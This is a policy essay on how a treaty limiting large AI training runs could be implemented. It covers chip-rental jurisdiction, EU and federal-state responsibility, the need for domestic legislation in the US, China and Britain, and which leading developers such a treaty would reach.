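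As a model for a treaty, the rule tracks ownership well but is a weak limit on training. At full rated speed, 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, so a Chinese company could rent slightly fewer chips than the threshold and exceed MIRI's limit within three weeks. The rule does not limit American companies.

The rule also has an unusual basis for jurisdiction. The United States claims authority over the chips wherever they are because they depend on American technology. If A in the example above were China, and the chips were American and numerous enough, the firm from D would need an American licence to keep renting them out, whether or not B agreed.

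Lawyers doubt that Congress gave the bureau this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that it supported a bill that would have expanded its authority. The bureau now says such rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the Global Times (2026).

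Allies have resisted similar claims. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to deliver it anyway, and the United States lifted the ban that November. Parties to a training limit could avoid such disputes among themselves by agreeing in the text that each may regulate companies whose ultimate parent is based in its territory, though a non-party could still object.

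### The EU, federal states and territories

The government that ratifies a treaty does not always have the power to carry it out. The EU can regulate AI models sold in its market, but under its founding treaties national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. If the EU alone agreed to a training limit, it could not promise that the French armed forces would observe it, so France would have to join as well.

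Other parties would then need to know whom to hold responsible. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a useful rule for this. The EU had to declare which subjects its members had transferred to it, and any other party may ask whether the EU or a member state is responsible for a particular matter. If the EU and the member state do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, both are liable.

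In a federal state, the central government answers for the whole country. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds a party for its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German prisoner in Arizona. The Court added that Arizona's governor had to comply with the country's international commitments. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and the Court later held the United States responsible for breaching the order.

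Central governments differ in how far they can impose a treaty on their regions. The US Supreme Court held in 1920 that Congress could protect migratory birds to carry out a treaty about Canada's birds, even if it could not otherwise do so. In 1937 Canada's highest court of appeal, then in London, held that a treaty does not let the Canadian parliament legislate on subjects that belong to the provinces. Canada might still be able to restrict AI training under the federal power over criminal law, but its government would want to settle whether it could before ratifying.

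Hong Kong and Macao have their own laws, and Beijing decides, after consulting each local government, whether a treaty China has joined applies there. This can leave outsiders unsure which treaties apply. A Macao company once brought a claim against Laos under a China-Laos investment treaty that did not mention Macao. China's government said the treaty did not apply there, but in 2016 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that it did, relying on the general rule in Article 29. The American chip rule avoids the question by treating Hong Kong as part of China and naming Macao separately, as Morrison Foerster point out.

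Governments can leave out overseas territories too. Denmark joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without Greenland, which was included several years later. Greenland's cold climate and hydropower would suit data centres. Britain's treaties generally cover territories such as the Cayman Islands only if Britain says so, either when it ratifies or later. A training limit should therefore apply to every territory whose foreign relations a party conducts, and should name Hong Kong and Macao.

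### From treaty to national law

A treaty approved by the US Senate may still be unenforceable in American courts. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas when the International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, because the police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed that the country had a duty under international law to comply. But it held that American courts could not enforce the ruling, because the treaties behind it were not "self-executing" and Congress had passed no law to carry it out. President Bush's order that Texas comply could not take the place of such a law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

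A training limit would very probably need legislation too. In Article IV of MIRI's draft, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" large runs, which reads as a promise to pass a law. In any case, American courts do not convict anyone of a federal crime unless Congress has created it. Article IX expressly requires parties to enact penalties for restricted research, but the draft has no equivalent for training runs.

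The law must also be clear. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of a woman who had an affair with her husband, and prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not plainly meant that law to cover such a local crime. A developer accused of exceeding a training limit would look for similar ambiguities, such as whether several connected runs count as one.

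An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote, but a president acting alone could not ban private training unless an existing law let him. A more promising option is an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by simple majorities, as they did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Congress could approve the agreement and pass the ban in the same bill. The government might also have to pay for privately owned chips that it moves into monitored buildings. MIRI suggests using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

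In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties. The constitution does not specify what effect a treaty has in Chinese courts, so the government usually relies on domestic laws and regulations. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. The government must also lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification by repeatedly voting against it.

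The three countries put the Chemical Weapons Convention into their law in a different order:

| State | National law | Ratified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Regulations, December 1995 | April 1997 | Law 16 months earlier |
| United Kingdom | Act of Parliament, April 1996 | May 1996 | Law one month earlier |
| United States | Act of Congress, October 1998 | April 1997 | Law 18 months later |

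For almost all of those 18 months, the United States was a party to the convention but had not passed the main law to implement it. It was quicker with the Montreal Protocol. Regulators used an older air pollution law to restrict ozone-depleting chemicals in August 1988, four months after ratification, and Congress passed a fuller ban in 1990.

An 18-month delay would be worse for AI than it was for chemical weapons, because American companies were not making chemical weapons. The United States would be in breach as soon as one of its developers exceeded the limit, even though the developer would have broken no domestic law. The simplest remedy is to require each state to certify, when it ratifies, that its domestic ban will apply from the day the treaty takes effect for that state.

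### Which developers a treaty would reach

The table lists thirteen leading developers in December 2026. Companies rarely disclose where they trained a particular model, so the last column is incomplete and relies partly on press reports.

| Developer | Headquarters | Publicly reported training sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Iowa, Texas |
| Anthropic | United States | Indiana |
| Google | United States | Several American data centres |
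| Meta | United States | Ohio |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | United States | Tennessee |
| DeepSeek | China | China |
| Alibaba | China | China, Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | China | China, Southeast Asia |
| Moonshot AI | China | Not known |
| Zhipu | China | Not known |
| Xiaomi | China | Not known |
| Mistral AI | France | France |
| Cohere | Canada | Not known |

The United States and China are home to eleven of the thirteen developers, including all those at the frontier. Which other states must join depends on how the treaty defines the developers that a party has to control.

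| Ground the treaty uses | States that must join to cover all thirteen |
|---|---|
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | United States, China, France, Canada |
| Place where the parent is incorporated | The same four, and the United Kingdom on behalf of the Cayman Islands |
| Place of training | United States, China, France, several Southeast Asian states, and any others where developers rent chips |

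The Cayman Islands appear because the parent companies of Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi are incorporated there. China could still regulate their Chinese subsidiaries, which do most of the companies' work. But if one of these parents trained a model in Malaysia through a Singaporean subsidiary, a treaty based only on place of incorporation might not require China to intervene.

A headquarters test needs the fewest ratifications, and the list of states it produces changes more slowly than a list of rented data centres. That list can still change, because companies can move. Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Some developers would consider moving to escape a training limit, so the state a developer leaves should have to keep the limit in force against it for a few years, at least until its new home state has joined the treaty.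 The old home state could enforce the limit against any staff, money or chips the developer left behind.
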